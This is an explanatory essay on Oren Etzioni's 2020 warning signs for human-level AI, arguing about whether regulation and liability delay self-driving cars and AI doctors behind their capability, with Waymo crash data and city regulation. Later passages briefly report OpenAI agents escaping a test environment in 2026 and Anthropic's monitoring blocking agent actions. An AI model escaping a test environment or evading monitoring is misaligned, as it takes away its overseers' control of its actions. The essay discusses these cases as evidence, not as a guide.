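# Do Self-Driving Cars and AI Doctors Warn of Advanced AI? The Objection from Regulation and Liability

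## Etzioni's warning signs and the argument built on them

Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive and how anyone would know it was close. In February 2020, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni named four achievements that would serve as early warnings. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners once carried underground because foul air would affect the birds first. Two of the four were self-driving cars and AI doctors. Neither existed in 2020 in the sense Etzioni meant, and he took this as a reason not to worry yet.

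One objection to this reasoning is that a car might drive as well as a person and still be missing from the roads because regulators forbid it, nobody has settled who pays after a crash, or passengers don't trust it. Similarly, a medical system might do a doctor's work but have no licence to practise. On this view, the absence of self-driving cars and AI doctors is weak evidence about what AI can do. The dispute depends on the distinction between capability and deployment. A *capability* is what a system can do at a stated level of reliability, whether or not anyone may use it. *Deployment* is use of the system by the public, without a human doing or checking each task.

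### The essay and its target

In 2020 Etzioni headed the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, and taught at the University of Washington. According to the Allen School's *Oren Etzioni, Professor Emeritus*, he pioneered meta-search and machine reading. He had already argued against fear of AI in "AI Won't Exterminate Us — it Will Empower Us" (2014) and "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity" (2016), both included in the University of Washington's list of his writings.

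Etzioni's usual opponent was Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* warns that an AI far more capable than people could be catastrophic. In the 2016 piece, Etzioni surveyed AI researchers and said their answers refuted the surveys Bostrom relied on. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, that Etzioni had not addressed the book's explanation of the danger, which was the source of its influence, and that a distant risk still deserves attention.

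Etzioni's 2020 essay, "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization", also appeared in MIT Technology Review. He wrote that people can speculate endlessly about superintelligence, and that it is better to ask what would alert them that it was near. He explained his motive that October in a conversation with the philosopher John Etchemendy, published as Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020). He said he had got tired of the "speculative back and forth" and wanted to put the question on "a more empirical footing".

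### The four canaries

Etzioni's (February 2020) first canary is an AI that formulates its own learning problems. He thought the phrase "machine learning" was misleading, since people choose the task, label the examples and decide what counts as an error, while the machine only does the statistics. A teenager learning to drive does the whole job herself. She picks a target such as parallel parking, notices that her angle was wrong, and takes in what the instructor says about the mirrors. Etzioni saw nothing close to this in 2020. Etchemendy told him it was the best of the canaries.

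Etzioni listed self-driving cars because driving demands life-and-death decisions in real time, in a physical world full of other drivers and pedestrians. AI could fail badly in unusual situations, and his example was a person in a wheelchair crossing the street. He listed AI doctors for a similar reason. Software could already read medical images with "superhuman accuracy", he wrote, but a doctor also interviews patients, thinks about complications and consults colleagues.

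The remaining canary is a limited version of the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine has reached human level when a person who converses with it can't tell it from a human. Etzioni tried it by talking with a voice assistant for a few minutes. He told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on "because it is too large" and asked what to do. Alexa couldn't give a useful answer, which depends on working out what "it" refers to. The canary would collapse if an AI could hold a substantive dialogue on a rich topic, and by that standard it collapsed some years ago. By 2019, GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, had already raised the best score on a set of such pronoun puzzles from 63% to about 71%, against roughly 92% for people. Etzioni has since told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that he followed ChatGPT's step-by-step instructions until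 he lost patience and asked which of them worked for the other.

Etzioni left two famous candidates off the list. He excluded victories at games such as Go because most of the intelligence behind them was human. People framed the problem and designed the solution, and they took years to carry a success from one narrow task to the next. DeepMind's program AlphaZero taught itself world-class Go in a few hours, yet in Etzioni's judgement it had hardly broadened its scope since 2017. He excluded the full Turing test because a machine that passed it would already be at human level, and many computer scientists expected superintelligence to follow soon after, so passing would come too late to be a warning. (Etchemendy disagreed, arguing that programs can pass by dodging questions. Etzioni granted that the test as usually run measures gullibility, and said he would begin a proper one by giving the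 machine the SAT, essays included.) A good canary must therefore be too broad for engineers to reach by hand-building a narrow system, and must come early enough to leave time to respond.

### What would count as a collapse

Etzioni set a strict standard for the self-driving car canary. He wrote that society should deploy limited self-driving cars as soon as they reduce accident rates, but that the canary has keeled over "only when human-level driving is achieved". For medicine, he asked for an AI that comes close to a human doctor's ability across many different tasks and in unanticipated circumstances. He distinguished this canary from the Turing test because the AI would not have to make a patient believe it was human.

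Both tests describe a capability, and neither mentions permits, licences, insurers or the number of vehicles on the road. For cars, Etzioni explicitly separated capability from deployment and put deployment first. His reason was the toll of ordinary driving, which he told Etchemendy was 40,000 deaths and more than a million injuries a year on American highways. Any technology that lowers those numbers is worth using, whatever its limits. So a taxi service that is safer than human drivers within one part of one city could be welcome and widely used even though the warning sign has not appeared.

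The presence or absence of self-driving cars on the road therefore does not settle whether this canary has collapsed. An observer has to find out how well the machine drives. The essay does not define "human-level driving" precisely. It could mean an accident rate no worse than a person's on the same streets, or the ability to go wherever a person can, including in snow and on unmapped roads. Etzioni's interest in atypical situations suggests the broader reading, but he proposed no threshold or measurement. Someone who wants to check the canary will be tempted to look at what is on the market, since that is easy to see.

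### The argument in steps

The reassuring conclusion of the essay rests on four premises.

1. Human-level AI is far off. Etzioni thought the field "decades away" from the versatility of a five-year-old child.
2. Before it arrives, canaries will collapse.
3. After a collapse there will be "ample time" to design off-switches and to settle which red lines AI must not cross.
4. Worry before then has a cost, because it draws attention from present problems such as AI's effect on jobs and discrimination by the systems that courts and lenders use.

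Etzioni concluded that until his warning signs appear, the AI researcher Andrew Ng is right to compare fear of evil AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars.

Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, posted notes on the essay the week it came out, and a commenter there offered a tighter version of the argument. In this version, the chance of human-level AI within a couple of decades is trivial, canaries will give warning if that changes, and there will then be enough time, so AI poses no existential risk worth mentioning. That conclusion is stronger than anything Etzioni wrote, but the reconstruction makes the weak premise easy to see. If there is a real chance that "ample time" is wrong, there is a real risk, even if the other premises hold. Most of the disagreement is about forecasts. Englander noted that Etzioni seemed to accept that superintelligence would put an unprepared world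 in great danger, and would probably side with the worried if he thought the date was much nearer or the interval after a canary's collapse was short.

Etzioni also needs the near-term chance to be very small because he compared Bostrom's case for preparation to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to live as a Christian. He said such reasoning proves too much, since one can equally imagine a god who punishes Christian acts. The comparison works only for minute probabilities. People wear seat belts and insure their houses against events that are unlikely on any given day, and they don't regard these precautions as Pascal's wagers.

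Live canaries are supposed to help justify a low probability. Etzioni said in October 2020 that if the canaries fall, AI is much closer than people thought, and that if they don't, the danger is "still just hypothetical", perhaps decades or centuries away. The second claim does not follow from the first. If a smoke alarm never rings without a fire, we can trust it when it rings, but we can rely on its silence only if it also rings at nearly every fire.

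Let *p* be the chance, before anyone checks the canary, that human-level AI is less than ten years away. Let *d* be the share of such cases in which the canary would already have fallen, and assume for simplicity that it never falls when human-level AI is further off. The chance after finding the canary alive is then *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 10%. If *d* is 95%, a live canary lowers the chance to about half of one percent. If *d* is 50%, the chance only falls to just over 5%. Anything that could keep a canary alive while AI advances lowers *d*, which makes a live canary weaker evidence that human-level AI is at least ten years away.

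### Brooks and the lower bound

Etzioni named the roboticist Rodney Brooks as an ally. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), Brooks had already drawn the same conclusion from slow progress on cars, and more starkly. He argued that a human-level AI should be able to drive a car, and that driving requires much less than general intelligence. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and then ran the start-up Aurora, expected driverless cars to spread onto the roads "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks concluded that AGI would take at least that long, and probably much longer. In a survey of 18 experts whose average date for AGI was 2099, he had answered 2200, and he later wished he had said 2300.

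This argument is valid as long as both halves concern capability. If human-level AI includes the ability to drive, and no machine can drive, then human-level AI does not exist. Urmson's figure, however, concerns deployment. A reader pointed out in the comments that in another interview Urmson had predicted small deployments within five years and a phase-in over the following decades. On that reading, the 30 to 50 years measure how long it takes to replace a fleet, which puts no bound on AGI. Brooks answered that Urmson meant full autonomy on any road at any time, and that the early services would run only in limited areas. He also told another commenter that he thought deployment was being held up by rare situations the cars could not handle. If he was right, deployment was a fair proxy for capability in 2019, but his explanation for the delay needs its own evidence.

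The lower bound is also weaker than Etzioni needs. It rules out human-level AI before competent driving, but it doesn't establish how long the interval between them would be, which could be fifty years or six months.

### Warning that comes too late

An early line-by-line reply to the essay addressed that interval. Its writer agreed that most of the canaries were valid warning signs. An AI that could do everything a doctor does would mean that human-level AI was close, the writer argued, so it made no sense to wait for one before preparing. Preparation might take many years, and the writer considered off-switches and red lines a naive idea of what it involved. The reply dates from the first weeks of the Covid outbreak, and the writer added that by Etzioni's reasoning a government could leave its disease-control agency unfunded until a local epidemic had begun.

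This is a serious difficulty for premise 3, and the way Etzioni chose his canaries makes it worse. He rejected the Turing test as a canary because an AI would pass it too late to serve as a warning. But an AI that matches doctors across a wide range of tasks and handles unexpected situations is already most of the way to human level. A more general skill is a better sign of human-level AI, but it probably leaves less time after it appears. Etzioni didn't estimate how much time would remain or argue that it would be long.

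Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, took up Etzioni's canary metaphor and looked for earlier signs. In their method, experts list the milestones on the way to some transformative event, map which milestones depend on which, and pick out as canaries those that underpin many others. They want the warning to arrive before deployment, because afterwards "it may already be too late to shape impacts". An AI that sets its own learning problems would fit their definition well, since so much else could follow from it. Self-driving cars and AI doctors are poor canaries by this definition because they are finished products that depend on a series of earlier abilities, so anyone who waits for them will learn late that those abilities exist.

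The objection about preparation and the objection from institutional lag are separate, and either could be right without the other. Critics who raise the first can accept that the warning signs will appear on schedule and in plain view, but they argue that too little time will be left to prepare. Institutional lag is the time between a capability and its deployment that is due to law, liability or lack of trust. Critics who raise this second objection argue that observers watching the roads and the clinics may see no warning sign even after the capability has arrived. A version of it came up in Etzioni's talk with Etchemendy, when the two discussed juries and lawsuits, but Etzioni did not raise it in his essay.

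### Etzioni in 2026

Six years later, in early 2026, Etzioni still rejected dramatic claims about AI, including the one by Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, that a new digital species is being born. "These are still tools," he told GeekWire, though he allowed that they were power tools. He had by then co-founded Vercept, a start-up that builds AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer), and he complained that an agent would save him an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. "We haven't achieved artificial reliability," he said, and he thought it was still some way off.

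Etzioni now sounds less inclined to wait before taking precautions. In October, Etzioni (2026) wrote in *Etzioni on AI* about his debate with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, a prominent proponent of the view that AI could destroy humanity. They disagreed about whether the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment that summer was a case of rogue AI or human error. They agreed that companies cannot regulate themselves and that an AI system should get only the access it needs.

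## The objection that deployment lags capability, and the replies

Three people came close to this objection in 2020, but none stated it in full. In the notes on Etzioni's essay, Englander wrote next to the canaries that we might "get the capabilities without actually being able to deploy them", and gave safety concerns as the reason. This one-sentence remark can mean two things. If regulators keep a car off the road because it still fails in snow, the capability isn't there yet, at least not at a useful level of reliability. The objection depends on the other case, in which the car is good enough but people's worries keep it off the road.

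A commenter on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI risk where the notes also appeared, described that case sarcastically, asking why we shouldn't hold robot drivers and doctors to standards no human could meet, and raise those standards whenever the machines come close. Another commenter recalled that Elon Musk thought it fair to require self-driving cars to be ten times safer than people. Under such a rule, a car that reached Etzioni's human-level driving would still have to become ten times safer before anyone could use it.

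In the October 2020 conversation that Stanford HAI published, Etchemendy put a legal version of the worry to Etzioni. Suppose self-driving cars are statistically far safer than people, and one of them kills a child. Jurors who study the car's exact record of the crash may see that an attentive human driver would have avoided it. Etchemendy feared that people would follow gut feeling over statistics and that major lawsuits would result. Etzioni was "very worried about that too", but he expected gradual adoption to solve the problem. He thought fully autonomous cars were further off than people had believed, so the public would have time to get used to them. In the meantime, the law could clearly assign responsibility to drivers who misuse partly automated cars and to manufacturers whose systems fail to work as specified, as with a faulty airbag.

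Both men were thinking about the lives that would be lost during a delay. They discussed the canaries next, but neither connected the two subjects. Etzioni's answer also doesn't meet the objection to using self-driving cars as a canary. Gradual adoption may well prevent a backlash, but it takes years, during which a car might already drive as well as a person while the law still requires someone at the wheel.

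### The argument and two invented examples

The three remarks suggest an argument with these premises:

1. People who treat self-driving cars and AI doctors as canaries mostly watch deployment, because it is easy to see.
2. Deployment takes permission, insurance and public trust as well as capability.
3. Permission, insurance and trust can take years to obtain after the capability exists.

If all three claims are true, the warning comes years late, and until then the absence of these products is weak evidence about what AI can do. The argument removes one reason for thinking that human-level AI is far away, but it doesn't show that it is near.

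Each year of institutional lag takes away a year of warning. (All the numbers in this example and the next are invented.) Suppose that a machine first drives as well as a person in year 0 and that human-level AI arrives in year 6. An observer who can test the machine has six years of warning. If institutional lag is four years, an observer who waits for driverless cars to enter ordinary use gets two years of warning, starting in year 4. If the lag is seven years, the cars enter ordinary use in year 7, a year after human-level AI arrives.

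The second example concerns what to believe in the meantime. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the capability already exists. Suppose also that if it did exist, there would be a 70% chance that institutions were still keeping it out of use, and that nobody deploys a system that lacks the capability. The observer looks around and sees no deployment. The chance that the capability exists but is still waiting is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, and the chance that it doesn't exist is 0.70. The new estimate is therefore

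0.21 / (0.21 + 0.70) ≈ 0.23.

The observer's estimate has fallen from 30% to about 23%, which gives little reason to worry less. If the chance of a delay were only 10%, the same observation would lower the estimate to about 4%.

A deployment would have changed the observer's estimate much more. On the assumptions above, it would have made the observer certain that the system was good enough. Even if there is a 2% chance that some reckless company deploys a system that isn't good enough, seeing a deployment raises the estimate from 30% to about 87%. The asymmetry arises because deployment requires several things at once. When it happens, all of them are probably in place, but when it doesn't, any one of them could be missing.

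The long absence of a technology is also better evidence about what machines could do in the past than about what they can do now. If institutional lag rarely exceeds five years, a lack of driverless cars on the roads would be good evidence that no machine could drive like a person a decade ago, but poor evidence about last year, which is the period an early warning has to cover.

### Measuring the skill directly

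Etzioni's tests describe capabilities, so he can answer premise 1 by proposing to measure the skill itself and ignore what is on sale. In the first example, this would restore the full six years of warning.

The practical problem is that the companies hold the data. One commenter on Englander's notes found their silence informative, arguing that a company would publicize it if its car were safer than a sober human in the conditions where most accidents happen, and that Tesla advertised figures only for the easy conditions. Another expected better data only after a crash, when a carmaker would have to persuade a jury. The argument from silence seems sound for a company that needs customers and permits, but it is weaker for a laboratory that would rather keep its results from competitors.

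Direct tests can also raise false alarms. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss this problem in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay arguing that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam. But the exam rewards recall of legal knowledge, at which language models excel, and hardly tests the skills lawyers use every day. Anyone who treated the exam as an early warning would have concluded too soon that AI could do a lawyer's job. Narayanan and Kapoor think the only sure test is to build the application and test it with professionals in realistic conditions.

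In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they also describe plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which evaluates AI agents, into an early warning system that would identify when agents have crossed the capability thresholds for large real-world effects in various fields. They think crossing a threshold is necessary for such effects but not always sufficient, so they separate capability from deployment much as Etzioni did for cars.

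### Learning from real use

Premise 3 assumes that the capability is complete before the waiting begins. Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to doubt this. Self-driving cars improved through a loop much like AlphaZero's games against itself. Better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which supplied better data for the next version. But a car's mistakes can kill people, so developers could expand each round only modestly, and the process took more than two decades, whereas AlphaZero needed hours. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting problem the capability-reliability gap, and they also see it in AI agents that book travel or handle customer service.

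If robot drivers need years of driving among the public to become good enough, few can already be good enough and only waiting for a permit, so their absence from the roads is decent evidence that the technology isn't ready. In the second example, the 70% would be much too high. Legal reform could not eliminate the remaining delay entirely, because part of it would be *validation time*, the time needed to gather enough evidence that a system is as safe as a person.

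Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting at the funder Open Philanthropy, pressed Narayanan on this point in their debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). She asked whether AI trained on games, code and simulations, where data is plentiful, could carry its skills over to messier work. She suspected that unreliability comes from weakness in one or two abilities, such as noticing one's own errors and learning from few examples. An AI that acquired those might not need millions of real cases in every trade. Narayanan accepted that this would count against the speed limit. He said the most convincing experiment would be to develop a real-world skill, such as self-driving, mostly in a laboratory. He thought the gap would probably take a long time to close, though it didn't logically have to.

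The reply is persuasive about cars, but it helps Etzioni less than it seems to. If caution slows how quickly self-driving cars learn, they are no more capable than their deployment suggests, and the canary is accurate about driving. It can still mislead people about AI in general, because research on other kinds of AI doesn't have to wait for cars to gather experience. A commenter on Englander's notes imagined that existing methods needed 100 million hours of recorded driving, which would take five years to collect. Self-driving cars would then arrive in five years without any new idea in AI, and when they arrived would depend on how many drivers agreed to carry a recording box.

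### Whether the danger would be late too

A late warning may do no harm, because institutions would also delay dangerous AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both the benefits and the risks of AI come with deployment, which gives governments and organisations many chances to intervene. They apply this even to AI that improves its own design, since many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. In the first example, human-level AI would exist in year 6 and enter general use in year 10. A warning in year 4 would again leave six years, because the two delays would cancel out.

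This applies to products that people choose to adopt, but not to a system that can do damage inside a laboratory before anyone licenses it. Cotra argued that the most cautious adopters, in fields such as medicine and law, determine when AI has taken over every job, while the first disaster requires only one place where somebody uses AI without such restraint. People who use AI to cause harm don't seek approval first. Cotra was most worried that companies would use their best systems for AI research, so that most of the effects on everyone else would arrive late and close together. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly grants that impacts may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

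The rules in 2023 were consistent with Cotra's worry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, described them in *AGI is easier than robotaxis* (2023), a post he called a "hot take" written in an hour. He observed that a company that wanted a million robotaxis on the road faced a great deal of red tape, while one that built AGI, connected it to the internet and gave it control of a data centre did not even have to report it.

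By 2026 AI agents were doing a great deal of work inside the companies that build them. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August. Its live monitoring system blocked about one action in 47,000. The OpenAI agents whose escape Etzioni and Tegmark debated got out during a test. These cases show that powerful systems can act on real computers without first passing through the institutions that delay self-driving taxis, though none of them amounts to a catastrophe.

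Narayanan thought Cotra's scenario unlikely because he expected much of the necessary learning to happen through deployment. He said he would count it as "really strong evidence" that he was wrong if outsiders could look inside AI companies and saw them deferring to AI across broad areas, with systems leading teams, handling procurement and moving large sums of money.

### Choosing other canaries

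One can also accept the objection and choose warning signs other than self-driving cars and AI doctors. Cremer and Whittlestone tried their method for identifying warning signs on human-level AI. They drew their milestones from interviews with 25 experts, in fields such as computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience, about the main limitations of current machine learning.

Three candidates emerged, none of which requires a licence. The first is the ability to form abstract representations whose parts an AI can separate and recombine, which they thought underlay grammar and mathematical reasoning. The second is flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise old interpretations. The third is the ability to reason about things not visible in a scene, such as a person's intentions.

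Cremer and Whittlestone mapped the dependencies without the group of experts that their method calls for, and they describe the map as far from definitive. Their proposed warning signs are harder to observe than a taxi with an empty driver's seat. Researchers could argue for years about whether a model's memory is flexible, and Etzioni wanted to avoid that sort of dispute. Cremer and Whittlestone would accept some false alarms to avoid missing a real one. That preference is reasonable if preparation has few downsides, but Etzioni probably would not share it, because he thinks worry distracts people from present harms.

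### Did the canaries that need no licence fall first?

The objection can be tested against Etzioni's own list of canaries. If institutions are holding back self-driving cars and AI doctors, then the two milestones on the list that need nobody's permission should arrive sooner: substantive conversation and AI that formulates its own learning problems.

The conversation canary collapsed early, and language models long ago caught up with people on the kind of pronoun puzzle that defeated Alexa. Narayanan and Kapoor say that large language models can arguably pass even the full Turing test, but that they only weakly meet the expectations people had attached to it. A commenter on an early *Response to Oren Etzioni* had foreseen some of this disappointment. The commenter wrote that the puzzles have such a rigid format that a high score would be less impressive than answering questions well from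 an expert trying to trip the machine up.

One canary, AI that formulates its own learning problems, is harder to judge. The closest public evidence comes from AI companies' own research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), Anthropic proposed tracking the share of its AI research and development that AI performs. It estimated that Claude led 26% of that work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

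Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 凤凰网 reported. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned it a level on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At "Leading", the level just below full autonomy, the AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction and a person supervises. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, and Claude did none of it with full autonomy.

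An earlier Anthropic experiment came closer to the question of who sets the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that the company took difficult moments from real research sessions and checked whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher had. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% the following April.

By Etzioni's strict wording, this canary is still alive, because people at Anthropic continue to supply the high-level instructions. But his picture of a machine that contributes only the statistics is badly out of date. The 26% should be treated as approximate because Claude had a role in grading its own maker's progress, though only a very large grading error could account for the whole rise from under 1%. The figure also bears on Narayanan's condition, since it shows a company handing over a good deal of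 research, but not procurement or large sums of money.

One of the two canaries that need no licence has collapsed and the other is unsteady, as the objection predicts. But these tasks may simply have been easier for machines. The internet already held enormous amounts of text, whereas driving data has to come from vehicles on the road. A car's mistakes are also more dangerous than a chatbot's. And a car has to carry its own computer. Kokotajlo estimated that making a Tesla's neural network ten times larger would add tens of thousands of dollars to the price and cut the range by 6%. He gave these technical reasons alongside the red tape, and we can't tell from the order of collapse how much each contributed.

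There is some evidence that the technical reasons matter a great deal. Narayanan found AI tools that write research reports more useful than agents that shop on the web, and he attributed this to the consequences of errors. A bad paragraph wastes a few minutes of the user's time, while a bad purchase wastes money. That difference alone was enough to make shopping agents lag behind, even though neither kind of tool needs a licence.

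If institutions are the main obstacle to deployment, AI should do well on realistic medical tests long before clinics let it practise alone, because much of a doctor's work consists of language, for which data is plentiful. Robotaxis should also spread first where the rules are loosest. One commenter on Englander's notes predicted in 2020 that China would allow existing self-driving cars on its streets and leave the remaining problems to the insurance market.

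## Self-driving cars: how much of the delay was institutional

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, runs the driverless taxi service with the best public record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury (roughly 180 instead of just over 1,000).

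In early September Waymo opened its service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the total to 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard 2026) gives a total, based on state data, of 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, about 51,000 a day. Waymo still accounts for only about one in every 15,000 miles driven in the US. Waymo (2026) put its distance at more than 4 million miles a week in June, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year.

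### How the comparison with people works

Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police crash records and traffic counts in the areas where the cars run. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo has driven most, and leave out freeways. They raise the human figure for injury crashes because people fail to report about a third of them to the police. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes. The Waymo and human rates both count crashed vehicles per mile, so a collision between two human-driven cars counts twice in the benchmark.

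The peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving up to January 2025. It divided crashes into eleven types. The largest improvement over human drivers was at intersections, where Waymo's rate of injury crashes between vehicles was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo also had lower rates of injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and it did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven types. This was the first study of a driverless service with enough miles to reach statistical conclusions about serious injuries.

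Kusano and colleagues work for Waymo, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made one for 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the researchers excluded duplicates and trivial scrapes and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. By city, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

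Empty cars make it harder to compare injuries in robotaxi crashes with injuries in human-driven ones. A robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt, and 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 were driven empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that, among crashes above a set level of severity, 28% of the driverless ones injured somebody, against 66% of the human ones. The share was 44% for driverless cars carrying a passenger, so empty seats explained about 42% of the gap. These figures describe how bad a crash is once it has happened, not how often crashes happen. Waymo's best answer is its record on airbags, which inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% rarer.

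Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end collisions, which make up nearly half of its injury crashes. It had 88 of them, compared with the 169 expected from the benchmark. Other drivers seem to cause most of these collisions. In Jang's data, which cover several companies, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead.

### Is this human-level driving?

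If human-level driving means crashing no more often than people do on the same streets, self-driving cars have reached it, and this canary has collapsed. They do not appear to have met the broader standard of driving wherever a person can. Waymo's cars are Level 4 on the industry's automation scale, meaning they need no human supervision under certain conditions. A Level 5 car would drive under all conditions, and IIHS states that none exists.

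Snow is the clearest gap. Waymo's 271.3 million miles all come from Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, where it rarely snows. Its service in Denver, where snow is common, is now entering its first winter. Heavy rain has also caused problems. Waymo suspended its Atlanta service after its cars couldn't handle floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The company also stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and resumed at the end of July. In December 2025, it had recalled its software because cars in Austin kept breaking a basic traffic rule by driving past stopped school buses.

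In confusing situations, the cars can also request information from a person at a remote centre. Hubbard counted 161,824 stops for this help in California in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides, or one every 200 miles. Waymo argues that the cars still do the driving, and that their crash rates could not be so low if they failed at the strange situations people meet over a lifetime. The second argument is a good one as far as safety goes. Cars that drive millions of miles a week regularly meet rare events, presumably including Etzioni's person in a wheelchair, and injury crashes with pedestrians are down 93%. But a car can stay safe by stopping to request help, and it would be unusual for a human driver to do that every 200 miles. The low crash rates therefore don't show whether the cars can work out unusual situations for themselves, which is what Etzioni wanted to know.

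All this evidence exists because Waymo chose to publish its mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. It found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, and 10 involving Zoox, another robotaxi company. Anyone who wanted to test the cars' driving skill directly, as Etzioni's defenders recommend, could therefore do so only for Waymo.

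### The same car under different laws

The best evidence for the objection comes from places that regulate the same car differently. *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails* (Bash, 2026) reports that a bill to legalise driverless taxis in Washington, D.C., failed on 12 November 2026 when a council committee deadlocked. Opponents cited jobs and timing, and said they had nothing against the technology. In October, Janeese Lewis George, a councilmember and the city's presumptive next mayor, had written that the District faced a jobs crisis and that "rushing the legalization of autonomous vehicles is irresponsible" (post reproduced in *JLG*, Prince Of Petworth, 2026). Her objection would apply just as much to a flawless car, and perhaps more, since a flawless car would displace more drivers.

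The bill would not have brought driverless taxis quickly even if it had passed. According to Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*, the council would first have had to fund the bill, the mayor would have had to sign it, and Congress would have had to review it. The transport department would then have had up to 225 days to open applications for commercial service. Each company would have needed at least 90 days and 75,000 miles of driverless testing inside the District before it could apply. Rogers thought paid rides unlikely before 2028. Each company could then have run at most 200 cars, and raising the limit would have required another law. The drafters evidently expected officials to be slow, because the bill treated an application as approved if the department missed its deadline.

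New York City was also still closed to driverless taxis in June 2026. State law has long required a driver to keep a hand on the wheel. In Minneapolis, the city council voted to require human monitors for robotaxis, the mayor vetoed the rule, and an attempt to override the veto failed on 15 October. Because the rule never took effect, the dispute is better evidence that institutions could delay robotaxis than of how long they have delayed them.

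All three cities get snow, which weakens these comparisons. Waymo may not be ready for Minneapolis in January, whatever the council decides. But the stated reason for the delay in Washington wasn't snow or any other limit of the car, and the cars could presumably work there for most of the year.

The institutional delay is clearer in San Diego. In mid-August 2026, California's utilities commission allowed Waymo to carry passengers there and in Sacramento, and to expand around San Francisco and Los Angeles (Sinkewicz 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). By 2 September, Waymo was opening rides to the public in San Diego. Since it could start within three weeks of approval, at least the last part of the delay there was a wait for the permit.

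### The states that said yes early

If law had been the main obstacle all along, driverless taxis should have appeared soon after the first states allowed them. In August 2015, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, ordered state agencies to support testing of self-driving cars. His second order, in March 2018, set terms for cars with nobody inside. Texas passed a law in 2017 that let cars operate without a human driver and barred cities from adding their own rules.

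Yet Waymo's choice of where to operate affected when driverless rides arrived more than how easy the law made it. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix only in 2020, and began limited operation in Austin in 2024, seven years after Texas changed its law. California required permits from two agencies but still got driverless rides before Texas, in San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

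Expanding the service took longer still. Waymo had driven a total of 56.7 million miles by January 2025, more than four years after the Phoenix opening. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring driverless cars, gives a total of 170.7 million by the end of that year. So Waymo drove about twice as far in 2025 as in all the years before. No ban held it back in Phoenix. Fear of lawsuits or of frightening the public may have made it cautious, which would also count as institutional lag, but a simpler explanation is that the cars weren't good enough yet, or that nobody could be sure they were. This fits Brooks's 2019 claim that rare situations were holding the cars up.

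Early permission also led to harm. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Governor Ducey then suspended Uber's tests in the state.

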